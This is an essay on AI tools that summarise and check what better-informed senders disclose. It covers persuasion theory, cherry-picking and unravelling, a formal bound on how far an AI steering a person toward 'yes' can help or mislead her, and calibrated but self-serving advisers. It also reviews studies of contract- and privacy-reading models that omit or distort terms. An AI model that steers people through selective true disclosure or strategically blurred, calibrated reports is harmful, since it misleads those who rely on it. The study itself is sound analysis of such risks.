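# AI aids that read, check and criticise what more capable senders tell us

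## Why limited listeners lose the protection that rational listeners have

An AI aid for listeners works for the person who receives a message. It may summarise a contract, check a company's claims against other sources, point out what a report leaves out, or argue against advice from an expert or another AI system. Such tools are needed when a sender knows more than the listener and chooses what to tell her. The sender may be a firm, a doctor, a lobbyist or an AI system more capable than the listener. Laws against fraud stop some senders from lying, but they do much less to stop senders from misleading listeners by choosing which true things to say.

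For decades, economists have studied how senders influence listeners, whom they usually call receivers. Two of their results are reassuring. The persuasion bound limits how often any sender can bring a listener to a strong belief. The unravelling argument shows that a sender who cannot lie ends up revealing everything. Both theorems assume a rational listener. The case for AI aids starts from the fact that hardly anyone facing a 300-page report is rational in this sense.

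### The persuasion bound

Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 0.3, her prior, before she hears a message, and a new probability, her posterior, afterwards. Suppose also that she updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using evidence, and knows how the sender's messages depend on the truth. Then her posterior, averaged over all the messages she might receive, equals her prior. This is because if she expected to end up at 0.4 on average, she should already be at 0.4.

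A cap follows in one step. Write p for the prior, q for the posterior and t for some threshold of belief. Posteriors are never negative, so the cases in which q reaches t contribute at least t × P(q ≥ t) to the average, and the average is p. Hence

P(q ≥ t) ≤ p / t.

If a rational listener starts out 30 per cent sure of a claim, no sender can make her 90 per cent sure or more in over a third of cases. When she is that sure, the claim is true at least nine times in ten, because her degree of belief matches how often the claim is true. So she ends up at least 90 per cent sure of a false claim in at most one case in thirty, whatever the sender does.

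Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender can reach the cap. In their example, a judge believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), but the law obliges him to report its full outcome. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. His best investigation gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent, which means 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants in every 100. When the judge sees such a result, she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. The prosecutor therefore gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants, or 0.3 / 0.5, the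 most that any investigation could secure.

The judge knows all this, including the prosecutor's motive. The bound only limits how often she is fooled. She gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as she would by acquitting everybody.

The prosecutor in this model has the unusual power to commit in advance to a method, and he cannot shade the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender's gain in their model is at least as large as in any other communication game, so the cap also holds for senders who make no commitments and are free to bluff or keep quiet.

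### Unravelling

A seller knows whether a used machine is good, fair or poor. Buyers would pay $100, $50 and $30 for the three grades, and think each equally likely. The seller can prove the grade at no cost or stay silent, but cannot lie. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's machine was average, they would pay $60 for it. The seller of a good machine would then prove its grade and collect $100. With good machines gone from the silent group, buyers would pay only $40 for a machine that is equally likely to be fair or poor, so the seller of a fair machine would prove its grade and collect $50. That leaves only poor machines in the silent group, so buyers can infer the grade from silence and pay $30.

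Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument for a monopolist, who faces no pressure from honest competitors. In Grossman's example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and its label may be vague but not false. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers assume the worst quality that the label allows, and the seller, foreseeing this, tells the whole truth. On this reasoning, a law against lying has the same effect as a law that requires disclosure.

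Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds N facts about a product, but the result requires that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N facts. The salesman then reports the k most favourable ones. This buyer learns less but is not fooled, because he assumes that every fact he did not see is no better than the worst one he did.

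Grossman set aside facts that are hard to convey. A patient might need four years of medical school to understand a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could easily say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could verify it. Much of what people most need to know from experts is as hard to explain as the ulcer research.

### What both results ask of the listener

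Taken together, the two results need a listener who does four things.

- She reads everything that the sender supplies.
- She knows how the sender chooses messages. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, stress this assumption. A prosecutor who claims guilt in every case conveys nothing to a judge who knows of the habit. A judge who does not know of it may convict every time.
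- She computes the posterior. For this she needs a list of the ways the world might be and a probability for each. Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's post on persuasive AI, doubts that anyone could write down such a list in most real cases.
- She treats silence as bad news, which requires her to know that the sender has something to be silent about.

Some other weaknesses leave the bound intact. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study a listener who forms the correct posterior but chooses her action with some random error. Her beliefs still average to her prior. They also find a drawback to making listeners more rational. When the sender cares only about the listener's action and not about the truth, the sender's best strategy reveals less to a more rational listener.

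### One report on twenty trials

An invented example shows how much each of the four matters. A firm sells a medical device, and a listener starts with a prior probability of 0.3 that it works. The firm has run twenty small trials. Each is favourable with probability 0.6 if the device works and 0.4 if it does not, so a favourable trial multiplies the odds that the device works by 1.5 and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. The firm publishes a 300-page report on the trials that contains no false sentences. A listener who reads it all and reasons correctly ends up with a probability of 0.5 or higher that the device works in about 22 per cent of cases, well below the cap of 60 per cent.

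Suppose that she reads only the two-page summary, which describes five favourable trials. If she knows that the firm always fills its summary with favourable trials, her probability that the device works rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, because even a useless device yields at least five favourable results in twenty trials about 95 per cent of the time. She has less information than if she had read the other 298 pages, but nobody has misled her. If she instead assumes that the five trials are typical of the rest of the report, her probability rises to 0.76.

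Reading every page does not protect a reader who is wrong about how the firm chose its material. Suppose the firm runs forty trials of a useless device, which will typically produce sixteen favourable results, and writes up only twenty. It can publish all sixteen favourable results with four unfavourable ones. A careful reader who believes that only twenty trials took place will then put the probability that the device works at 0.98.

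She can also miscount the evidence when the report leaves nothing out. Suppose the report covers all twenty trials, eight favourable and twelve not, but describes each favourable trial twice, once in the clinical section and once in an expert's commentary. Counting each trial once would lower her probability to 0.08. If she doesn't notice the repetition, she counts sixteen favourable results against twelve unfavourable ones, and her probability rises to 0.68.

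In the last case, the firm publishes only the eight favourable trials, and the listener knows that it ran twenty. By the unravelling argument, she should count the missing twelve as failures, which again gives 0.08. If she treats them as uninformative, she reaches 0.92. Experiments can measure how often real people make this mistake.

The persuasion bound limits how often a sender can produce such beliefs, so the test is to count firms. Thirty per cent of the firms sell a device that works.

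| What the listener does | Belief she reaches | Share of firms that can bring her there | Cap if she were rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the summary as typical of the report | 0.76 | 96% | 39% |
| Does not know that the firm ran forty trials | 0.98 or more | 69% | 31% |
| Counts a trial told twice as two trials | 0.68 or more | 70% | 44% |
| Treats missing trials as no news | 0.92 or more | 70% | 33% |

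In every row, the firm exceeds the cap without making a false statement. Different odds would give different figures, and a larger stock of trials would make things worse because the firm would have more to choose from.

### What it costs to process a disclosure

Listeners need not be foolish for this to happen, since it may be sensible to skip 298 pages. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) reviews research on how investors process company reports and divides that process into three steps, each with its own cost.

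Awareness is the effort of noticing that a disclosure exists. An investor must watch the regulator's database for new filings, or skim an annual report for a particular footnote, and may not know that such reports ever contain the item she needs. Acquisition is the effort of getting the fact out of the document in a usable form. This takes little effort for a simple notice that an executive has sold shares, more for a detail deep in the footnotes, and more still for the tone of a manager's voice on a conference call. Integration is the effort of combining the facts into a judgement, such as what the company is worth. It has no natural end, because further effort keeps making the estimate somewhat better.

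In the device example, the listener must learn that there is an appendix with all twenty trials, turn its tables into a count of results, and work out what the count implies. Putting the appendix online in a searchable format would help with the first two steps but do little for the third, and Blankespoor and colleagues make the same point about company filings in general. Regulators who respond to misleading documents by requiring more disclosure can therefore do little for a limited listener, or even leave her worse off if the added pages make the important ones harder to find.

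Time spent on one document is time taken from others. Blankespoor and colleagues find signs of this even among sophisticated investors, who give each company less attention on days when many companies announce earnings. Their review also reports evidence that some managers adjust the content, quantity and timing of disclosures, some to make investors' work easier and some to exploit its difficulty. Sophisticated investors have money at stake and often have staff to help them. Someone agreeing to a phone contract has less reason to do this work and fewer means to do it.

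The three difficulties all concern material that the sender has released. A listener who overcame all three would still not know about the twenty trials that the firm ran and never mentioned.

### Persuasive facts are hard to find and easy to accept

Besides their limits in reading and arithmetic, listeners are limited in working out which facts together make a case, and the sender has a structural advantage at this task. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a computational problem. The sender holds a set of true facts and must determine whether some selection of them would lead the listener to believe a claim with at least a given probability.

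Wojtowicz proves that choosing which facts will persuade a listener is an NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a proposed selection quickly, but no fast method finds one in every case unless P equals NP, which is an open question in computer science. With twenty facts there are about a million possible selections, and with forty about a trillion. The sender can't judge the facts one at a time, because each new fact can change what all the others suggest. The proof uses an older puzzle called exact cover, in which one must choose from overlapping groups so that every member appears in exactly one chosen group. Wojtowicz constructs facts that make the listener certain only when the sender's selection solves the puzzle, so a fast method for persuasion would also solve exact cover quickly.

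The listener can quickly check whether the reported facts, taken as given, support the claim, but this does not protect her. In Wojtowicz's model, she updates on the facts themselves without allowing for how the sender picked them, which is the mistake of the reader who did not know about the forty trials. To answer the sender, she would need to find a different selection of facts that lowers belief in the claim. That is the same search with the claim reversed, and it is just as hard in general.

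This difficulty may not restrain senders much. It is a worst-case result, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is easy in some settings. In the device trials, for example, the firm need only sort its results and take the best. Dughmi and Xu, who study the sender's problem in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, find that computing the value of the best strategy can be intractable, but that a sender can quickly find a nearly optimal strategy by working from samples. So the difficulty probably protects listeners mainly from senders with little computing power or skill, and more capable AI systems will have plenty of both.

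### The proposal

People have long paid others to read or work out what they cannot. Blankespoor and colleagues find compelling evidence that data providers and journalists make disclosures easier for investors to process and change how markets respond to them. But journalists cover companies that many readers care about, so someone trying to understand their own lease can't rely on them for help.

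The proposal is to give each listener an AI aid that supplies the capacity they lack. In the device example, the aid would find the appendix, count the trials, notice that two passages describe the same trial, ask what happened to the twelve trials the report leaves out, and look for facts that count against the claim. Some tools already do part of this, such as "smart readers", language models that simplify or score contracts and privacy policies. If the aid did all of this well, a limited listener might regain the protection that a rational listener has in theory.

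However, she would be reading the aid's two pages instead of the firm's. Her beliefs stay within the bound only if she knows how the aid decides what to include.

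## What a perfectly loyal aid would restore

In a simple model, the aid turns the sender's message into a report, which may be a summary, a probability or just the word "clean". The listener sees only the report and acts on it.

Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022) study chains of this kind in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*. Their examples of go-betweens include a chief executive who passes the board's information to a team leader, and newspapers that report what politicians tell them. In their model, a go-between may have her own goals. She sees only what the previous party sent, so she can pass it on or make it less informative, but she cannot add to it. Each party knows the policies of everyone earlier in the chain.

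An aid and a limited listener together act like one rational listener under four conditions:

- The aid reads everything the sender supplies, including the appendix on page 280.
- It works from the listener's prior and towards her goals. If she starts at 0.3, so does the aid, and it weighs the possible mistakes as she would.
- It has a correct account of how the sender selects messages. If a firm runs forty trials and writes up twenty, the aid allows for this.
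- The listener believes the report exactly as far as it deserves. If devices that the aid rates at 0.08 work 8 per cent of the time, she believes 0.08.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) provides a measure for the last condition. It defines the appropriate level of reliance as how often a rational Bayesian with the same information would side with the AI when a person and the AI make different recommendations.

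### Why the bound returns

After reading the sender's message, the aid assigns the claim a probability. If the aid meets the first three conditions, the average of this probability over all the messages the sender might send equals the prior, as it would for any rational reader. Several messages may lead to the same report, so the listener's correct posterior on hearing a report is the average of the aid's probabilities over the messages that produce it. Averaging within each report doesn't change the overall average, so her posteriors also average to the prior, and the cap follows as before.

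Suppose the firm with twenty trials of a device covers them all in its report. The aid counts the trials and tells the listener only whether the device is more likely than not to work. It reports "more likely" in about 22 per cent of cases, and the device works in 82 per cent of those. When it reports "less likely", the device works in 16 per cent of cases. If the listener knows these figures, her estimate moves from 0.30 to either 0.82 or 0.16, and its average over all cases is still 0.30. She loses some detail but is no easier to fool than someone who read all 300 pages.

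The fourth condition matters most here. The first three determine how much of the sender's information reaches the listener, and the fourth keeps her from believing too much of it. An aid can be quite bad without breaking the bound, provided the listener knows how bad it is. For example, an aid that reads only the firm's two-page summary and takes it as typical will report 0.76 for almost every device, good or useless. A listener who knows this should believe 0.31 when the aid reports 0.76. Dughmi and Xu point out that a signal has no meaning beyond the posterior it induces, and this applies to an aid's reports as much as to a prosecutor's.

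Even a tiny mismatch between the aid's prior and the listener's can change what she does. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives an example. A third of a seller's apples are good. He calls every good apple "probably good", along with 49.9 per cent of the bad ones, and a buyer who knows this buys about two apples in three. If she instead starts from a prior of 0.32, she never buys at all. This hurts the seller badly but hardly matters to the buyer, because his best strategy leaves her almost indifferent between buying and not buying. Small errors in a loyal aid's prior should therefore do the listener little harm against a sender who leaves her almost indifferent in this way, but large errors could do more.

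Arieli and colleagues prove that adding a go-between never raises the sender's best payoff above what he could get by facing a rational listener directly. A loyal aid doesn't lower it either. More information never makes a rational decision maker worse off, so an aid that shares her goals has no reason to obscure what the sender reveals. The prosecutor who won 60 convictions per 100 defendants from a fully rational judge would also win 60 from a limited judge with a perfect aid.

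### Protection without benefit

That judge was right in 70 cases out of 100 with or without the prosecutor. A perfect aid cannot improve on this by reading his message more carefully, because the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce nothing useful to her.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how general this is in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. They consider an AI that knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions and a person who knows only the prior. She wants to answer as many questions correctly as possible, while the AI wants her to answer "yes" as often as possible, whatever the truth. The AI commits to a way of choosing messages, she knows what it is, and she answers "yes" when the odds are exactly even. Write R₀ for the number of questions she would get right, on average, from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that, when the AI does the best it can for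 itself, the number she gets right is at most

(n + R₀) / 2.

In other words, the messages close at most half of the gap between her score from guessing and her score if she knew everything. Since she can get at least half the questions right by guessing, the messages multiply her score by at most 3/2.

To prove this, we give her one point for each question she gets right and the AI one point for each question she answers "yes". When the true answer is "no", the total is always one, because she either says "no" and is right or says "yes" and is wrong. When the true answer is "yes", the total is at most two. Over all n questions, the two scores therefore add up to at most n plus the expected number of true "yes" answers, so a high score for the AI limits how high hers can be.

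The second step shows that the AI can always secure a fairly high score. The AI draws a fake set of answers at random from the prior and sends it with the real set, without indicating which is which. She gives each set a probability of one half, so she says "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". The AI's best strategy must score at least as high as this one, and the score this one guarantees is enough to give the limit above.

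Her actual gain can be smaller than this limit, and it is zero whenever the questions are independent of each other. The prosecutor's single question is the simplest case. She can gain when the answers are correlated, as in an example by Yachbes and Tardos with six questions and a prior that allows only six combinations of answers. From the prior alone, she gets 3.1 questions right on average. The AI's best strategy makes her say "yes" five times on average, and it also raises her score to 3.9. To push her towards "yes" on several questions at once, the AI has to send the same message for particular combinations, and these often share some answers. For instance, it sends one message for both yes-no-no-yes-no-yes and yes-no-no-yes-yes-no, so she learns the first four answers for certain and has to guess only the last two.

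In this example, her score improves by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.258, which rules out 5/4 as a general upper limit. The best possible limit lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open. They also show that gains are small when correlation is weak. If no combination of answers is more than 5 per cent less likely than it would be under independence, her score improves by at most 10 per cent. These results concern one stylised conflict of interest, in which the AI always wants a "yes". A sender whose goals are closer to the listener's could be far more useful to her.

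The ceiling also applies only to an aid that works from the sender's message alone. Suppose that the judge's aid can run its own test of guilt, which is right 80 per cent of the time. With the test alone, she would follow it and be right in 80 cases out of 100. With both the test and the prosecutor's investigation, she acquits the 40 defendants whom the investigation clears, all of them innocent, and follows the test for the other 60, which makes her right in 88 cases. This figure assumes that the prosecutor does not redesign his investigation once he learns of the test. His evidence is now valuable to her because she can combine it with the test. Her posteriors still average 0.3, so the persuasion bound is unchanged, and the improvement comes entirely from the new evidence.

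### An aid that makes mistakes

No real aid meets the four conditions perfectly, but an imperfect one can still be very useful. Suppose that 30 per cent of the contracts a listener receives contain a harmful term. Her aid flags suspicious contracts and passes the rest as clean. It passes 10 per cent of the harmful contracts (its miss rate) and flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). In a thousand contracts, the results are as follows.

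| | Flagged | Passed as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Harmless | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

Of the 695 contracts that the aid passes, 30 are harmful, or about 4.3 per cent. Of the 305 that it flags, 270 are harmful, or about 89 per cent. A listener who signs the contracts it passes and rejects the ones it flags makes the right choice 935 times in a thousand, compared with 700 if she signed them all and 300 if she rejected them all.

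She should therefore take "clean" to mean a 4.3 per cent chance of harm. That figure depends on the market as well as the aid. If she moves to a market in which 60 per cent of contracts are harmful, the same aid, with the same error rates, will pass 440 contracts in a thousand, of which 60 are harmful, and "clean" will mean a 13.6 per cent chance of harm. So the aid has to share her prior, or she at least has to know which prior it uses.

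Her goals matter just as much. If signing a harmful contract costs her ten times what she gains from a harmless one, she should sign whenever the chance of harm is below one in eleven, so a clean report is good enough. If it costs her thirty times as much, the threshold is one in thirty-one, or 3.2 per cent, and she should not sign even the contracts that the aid passes. The aid is then useless to her unless someone adjusts it to miss fewer harmful contracts, which would probably cause more false alarms. An aid that reported a probability for each contract would partly solve this, because every listener could apply her own threshold. But she would then have to know how far to trust each probability, not just how far to trust a clean report.

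### When telling the listener everything is not best

The model so far suggests that a loyal aid should pass on everything it has found. This is right for a listener who can absorb any report without effort, but such a listener would have less need of an aid.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, consider an adviser who wants only good decisions and a listener who also wants to save effort. Their example is a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each statement is true, false or uncertain. The student may answer anywhere on the scale between true and false, and loses marks according to the squared distance from the right answer. When attention takes little enough effort, the teacher can explain everything. When it takes a moderate amount, she does better to distort. At the lower end of that range, she should present some of the true or false statements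 as uncertain, and at the higher end she should stress only one side of some uncertain ones. Removing some distinctions stops the student from spending effort on the wrong ones. Full disclosure is always best when there are only two possibilities, because the student then has only one distinction to learn.

An aid that finds thirty problems in a lease and reports only the worst three may be acting loyally. But the condition that it should share the listener's goals is ambiguous. For example, a teacher may care only about a student's exam result, while the student also cares about how much effort it takes.

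The same ambiguity explains how accurate advice can lead to worse decisions. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision maker who knows exactly how reliable the AI is, updates correctly on its advice, and then chooses how much further checking to do. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Severe cases (10 per cent) gain 3 from treatment, low-risk cases (30 per cent) gain 1, and the remaining 60 per cent lose 3. Without AI, the doctor runs tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average. Subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves 0.120.

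Now an AI flags every severe case without error, and the doctor treats the flagged patients. Treatment would harm two in three of the rest, odds lopsided enough that further tests are not worth their cost. She therefore treats none of them, including the low-risk patients whom her tests would sometimes have picked out. Her decisions are worth 0.300, about 17.6 per cent less than before. Her patients are worse off, although she is better off because she no longer pays for tests.

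Chen and colleagues prove that this never happens when there are only two possibilities, such as harmful and harmless, at least for the broad class of measures of checking effort they study. With three or more possibilities it can happen, and making advice easier to interpret can also lower the quality of decisions. Wherever this kind of harmful advice is possible, some sequence of increasingly informative AIs makes decisions first worse and then better. Part of the danger is that an aid may be good enough to make the listener stop checking even though it can't adequately replace those checks.

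An aid can sometimes do more than restore the position of a rational listener who reads the message directly. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2019) describes an executive who must decide whether to close a branch that has a two in three chance of being viable. The branch manager knows whether it is viable, and wants it to stay open either way. He would like to invest in new equipment only if the branch is viable, but he cares more about keeping it open than about investing correctly. If the executive can see whether he invests, he makes the same choice in both situations so that she learns nothing from it. She keeps the branch open, and is right two-thirds of the time.

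Suppose that a neutral middle manager watches the branch instead. If the branch manager invests, the middle manager always reports "fine". If he does not, the middle manager reports "fine" half the time and "bad" the other half. The manager of a failing branch who does not invest now has an even chance of survival, which is just enough to make honesty worthwhile for him. The executive closes the branch when she hears "bad" and is right five-sixths of the time. She learns more from these reports than she would from reports that always revealed whether the manager had invested.

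This is consistent with the earlier result that a loyal aid has no reason to blur, because the order of commitment differs. In the model of Arieli and colleagues, the sender fixes his policy first and the go-between responds to it, whereas in Whitmeyer's the listener fixes the go-between's policy first, which changes how the sender behaves. The scheme works only if the middle manager actually keeps quiet half the time, and the executive would destroy it by looking at the branch herself to check.

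### The aid as a second sender

Someone who acts on an aid's report without reading the original message has a new sender, the aid, which has information she lacks and determines what reaches her. Everything in the theory of persuasion that applied to the firm now applies to the aid and to whoever built it. This makes no difference if the aid is perfectly loyal, but an aid may also serve other interests, such as those of someone who pays for its recommendations.

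Adding further aids also has complicated effects. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which the sender wants the listener to know the whole truth, but the first go-between prefers to blur it and would do so if she were the only one. If a second go-between follows her, he would blur her version further, which would leave her worse off, so she passes on everything and the listener learns the truth. The second go-between helps both the sender and the listener in this example, but in other cases one who helps the sender may not help the listener.

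A listener who relies on an aid has exchanged one sender for another, but she no longer needs to know how each firm chooses what to tell her. A person may deal with hundreds of firms in her life, most of them once, and has little hope of learning their policies, but she may use the same aid for all of them. She must now know the aid's policy, however, and if she is wrong about it, the bound fails in the same way as before.

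In the contract example, the listener believes the miss rate is 10 per cent, so on hearing "clean" she is 95.7 per cent sure the contract is harmless. A rational listener who starts out 70 per cent sure could become that confident in at most 73 per cent of cases. Suppose the true miss rate is higher, perhaps because the developer tested the aid on easier contracts or because senders have learned what it misses.

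| True miss rate | Contracts passed as clean | Harmful share of those |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.5% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 75.5% | 11.9% |
| 60% | 84.5% | 21.3% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 30.0% |

Her confidence is the same in every row. From the second row on, she reaches it more often than any sender could get a rational listener to. In the last row, the aid flags harmful and harmless contracts equally often, so its reports are worthless, yet she is 95.7 per cent sure that she is safe in 95 per cent of cases.

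She can still go wrong when she knows the error rates. Suppose she notices an odd renewal clause, which rightly triples the odds that the contract is harmful and raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.56. Her aid then warns her about the contract because of the same clause. If she treats the warning as fresh evidence and triples the odds again, the probability rises to 0.79. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define the benefit of AI advice as the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. For a rational person the penalty is zero, so advice can't hurt her. For someone who double-counts, whether advice helps depends on how much of the AI's evidence she already has. When they share little, advice always helps. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes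 her decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When the overlap is large, she does better to decide alone or to leave the decision to the AI.

The aid's own reasoning is a further source of error. A rational reader's posteriors average out to her prior, so nobody can predict from the prior alone which way she will change her mind. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have this property. Models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper given its reviews. A second model scored how strongly each answer favoured a claim at the start and end of the reasoning. The paper then measured how well the starting belief predicted the change. For a rational reasoner, the slope of this relationship is zero. A slope of 0.1 would mean that a model which starts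 20 points more confident on one question than on another ends up, on average, 22 points more confident.

He and colleagues found positive slopes across many models, prompts and subjects, so the models tended to become more confident in their initial views as they reasoned. Steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, are now old, and the scores measure what the models wrote, which may differ from any internal estimate. Still, the results show that we can't assume a language model is the rational reader of the theory. An aid with this fault would tend to stick too closely to its first impression from the sender's summary after reading the appendix. The listener could correct for this only if someone had measured it.

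Measuring an aid is at least easier than working out its policy from the inside. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) considers a listener who knows neither the prior nor how her adviser chooses forecasts. She keeps a record and checks, for example, whether it rained on about 60 per cent of the days when the adviser gave a 60 per cent chance of rain. She takes the forecasts at face value as long as they pass this test, called calibration, and stops listening when they fail. Over a long enough record, this gives her the fourth condition without any theory of the adviser's motives.

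Calibration does not ensure that forecasts are informative. In Jain and Perchet's example, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8, so an honest adviser would forecast an 80 per cent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one. An adviser who mixes these into forecasts of 60 and 40 per cent also passes the calibration test, while one who exaggerates them to 100 and 0 fails. In general, calibration lets an adviser merge honest forecasts into vaguer ones but not invent sharper ones. Jain and Perchet prove that an adviser with interests of his own can use this freedom to do as well, in the long run, as a sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. An aid that favoured convictions could report "even odds" for 60 defendants in every 100 and "innocent" for the other 40. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the judge would be no better off than with the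 prosecutor.

A good average can also hide a bad record with particular senders. Suppose that the aid misses 10 per cent of harmful contracts from nine-tenths of firms and 60 per cent from the remaining tenth, which write their contracts more cunningly. Overall, 6.3 per cent of the contracts it passes are harmful. A listener who assigns that risk to every passed contract is perfectly calibrated across all of them, but the right figure for a contract from one of the cunning firms is 21.3 per cent. She will learn this only if someone keeps a separate record for those firms.

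## Digesting contracts, privacy policies and company filings

A perfectly loyal aid reads the whole document and passes on whatever matters to the listener. Existing tools shorten the document in several steps, and each step can lose or distort something.

### From document to digest

Most of these tools handle contracts and privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), Arbel and Becher set out the idea of "smart readers", arguing that a language model can simplify legal language, tailor the presentation to the reader, interpret terms, and rank a contract against others by quality. They also warned that sophisticated firms could exploit the models, and that judges and policymakers might become less vigilant too soon if contracts came to seem transparent.

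*TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2026) is a reading tool for terms of service. It first splits each policy into chunks of one or more paragraphs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then writes one-sentence summaries of at most 12 words, each tied to the exact passage it covers. A lower limit broke the text into too many pieces, and a higher one made the summaries hard to skim. Next, GPT-4o classifies each passage by whether it gives control to the company, the user or neither, and by whether it is relevant to the particular user. The reader sees the summaries in red, yellow or green, with paler colours for the less relevant ones, and can click any of them to see the original wording.

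An aid can't save effort by relying on the sender's headings and summaries. Before building TermSight, Huang and colleagues watched 20 people read the terms of large websites. One skipped a section headed "Content", which covered the company's rights over users' posts. Another read the company's summary and later found that it left out the company's right to close accounts for no reason.

TermSight tries to meet the condition that an aid should share the listener's goals by judging relevance from a short description of the reader, such as "a buyer who rarely posts reviews". People want different things from the same contract. Of the 20, 11 wanted to know about data collection, eight about intellectual property and seven about purchases and returns. If the description is wrong, the tool will fade out the clause the reader needed.

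Other tools give a score. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann built and tested one of these, a browser extension called PRISMe (*You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, 2025). It fetches a website's privacy policy in the background, and GPT-4o chooses criteria that suit the site and rates the policy on each from 1 to 5. The extension averages the ratings and shows a green smiley above 3, a yellow one from 2.5 to 3 and a red one below 2.5. A policy with four 5s and a 1 averages 4.2 and gets a green smiley, even if the 1 is for selling health records. Clicking on the smiley opens a list of every criterion rated below 3, and some people who tried PRISMe noticed that the list and the smiley didn't match.

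Comparing documents is harder than scoring one. Because PRISMe chooses new criteria for each site, two scores may measure different things, and several users complained about this. An older tool, PrivacyCheck, scores every policy on the same 20 questions and compares the result with the scores of three competitors. Its scores are comparable, but it misses anything the 20 questions don't cover.

TermSight and PRISMe also answer questions. TermSight searches for the chunks of text closest in meaning to the question and has GPT-4o answer from those, so the answer can be no better than the chunks it finds. Splitting a document can also remove context needed for classification. Huang and colleagues checked 116 passages and found five that GPT-4o had classified imperfectly for this reason. Freiberger and colleagues found problems in 60 of PRISMe's 368 chat answers. Thirteen were incomplete because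 the tool had downloaded only part of the policy. In 12, the model left out relevant information unless the user explicitly asked for it. In another 12, it copied the policy's reassuring marketing language, passing the sender's slant on to the user.

### What simplifying loses

*How Smart are Smart Readers?*, a later study by Arbel and Becher, tested smart readers on real consumer contracts and policies, using GPT-4, early versions of Claude and other models of that generation. The models cut the length of contracts by 49 per cent, according to the abstract in a Public Citizen blog post, *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*. Another version of the abstract gives 66.9 per cent, and a saving of almost 15 minutes' reading time. In both versions, college-level texts became readable for fifth-grade pupils, who are about ten or eleven years old. According to a machine-made summary of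 the study on Arbel's website (2024), that was the best model's result. The average improvement was about one and a half school grades, for contracts that typically required 10 to 14 years of schooling, and some models made the text harder to read.

Readability formulas mostly count long sentences and rare words, so a simplified clause can score well and still be wrong. The study's clause-by-clause comparison is more telling, and shows that some of GPT-4's simplifications made a contract look more favourable to the user than it was. For example, its version of Airbnb's privacy policy left out the sharing of friend lists. Amazon's terms pass the risk of loss to the buyer once a parcel reaches the carrier. GPT-4 wrote that the goods "are yours" from that point, which hardly makes clear that the buyer bears the loss if the parcel never arrives.

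Other simplifications made the contract look harsher. Netflix refuses refunds only where the law allows it to, but the simplified clause ruled them out altogether. The simplified version of the Wall Street Journal's arbitration clause dropped the customer's right to take complaints to state or federal agencies. A customer who believed these versions might give up a refund or a complaint she was entitled to. Since the errors run in both directions, she can't correct for them just by being more suspicious of every contract.

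Legal terms are particularly hard to simplify. One simplification replaced "consequential damages" with "follow-on damages", which may seem equivalent to a layperson but has no settled meaning in court. Only the original wording binds the parties, so TermSight keeps it one click away.

The study also looked at 11 "traps" for unwary customers in Spotify's terms. Two models each caught most of them but missed different ones, so using both might catch more than using either alone. Arbel and Becher conclude that smart readers cannot replace a lawyer but could be effective for the many everyday transactions in which nobody would hire one. That is a low standard, but a fair one for someone who would otherwise read nothing.

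### Finding the harmful clauses

Many readers would skip even the simplified text if a tool could reliably point out the dangerous clauses. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt, CLAUDETTE, whose developers labelled the clauses of 50 online contracts by hand and trained several kinds of classifier on them. Features based on words often worked better than more complex ones based on sentence structure. The labels mark clauses that may be unfair under European Union consumer law, such as those that limit the company's liability, let it change the terms on its own or force disputes into arbitration. A later version of the dataset has 9,414 clauses, of which 1,032 (11 per cent) are labelled unfair.

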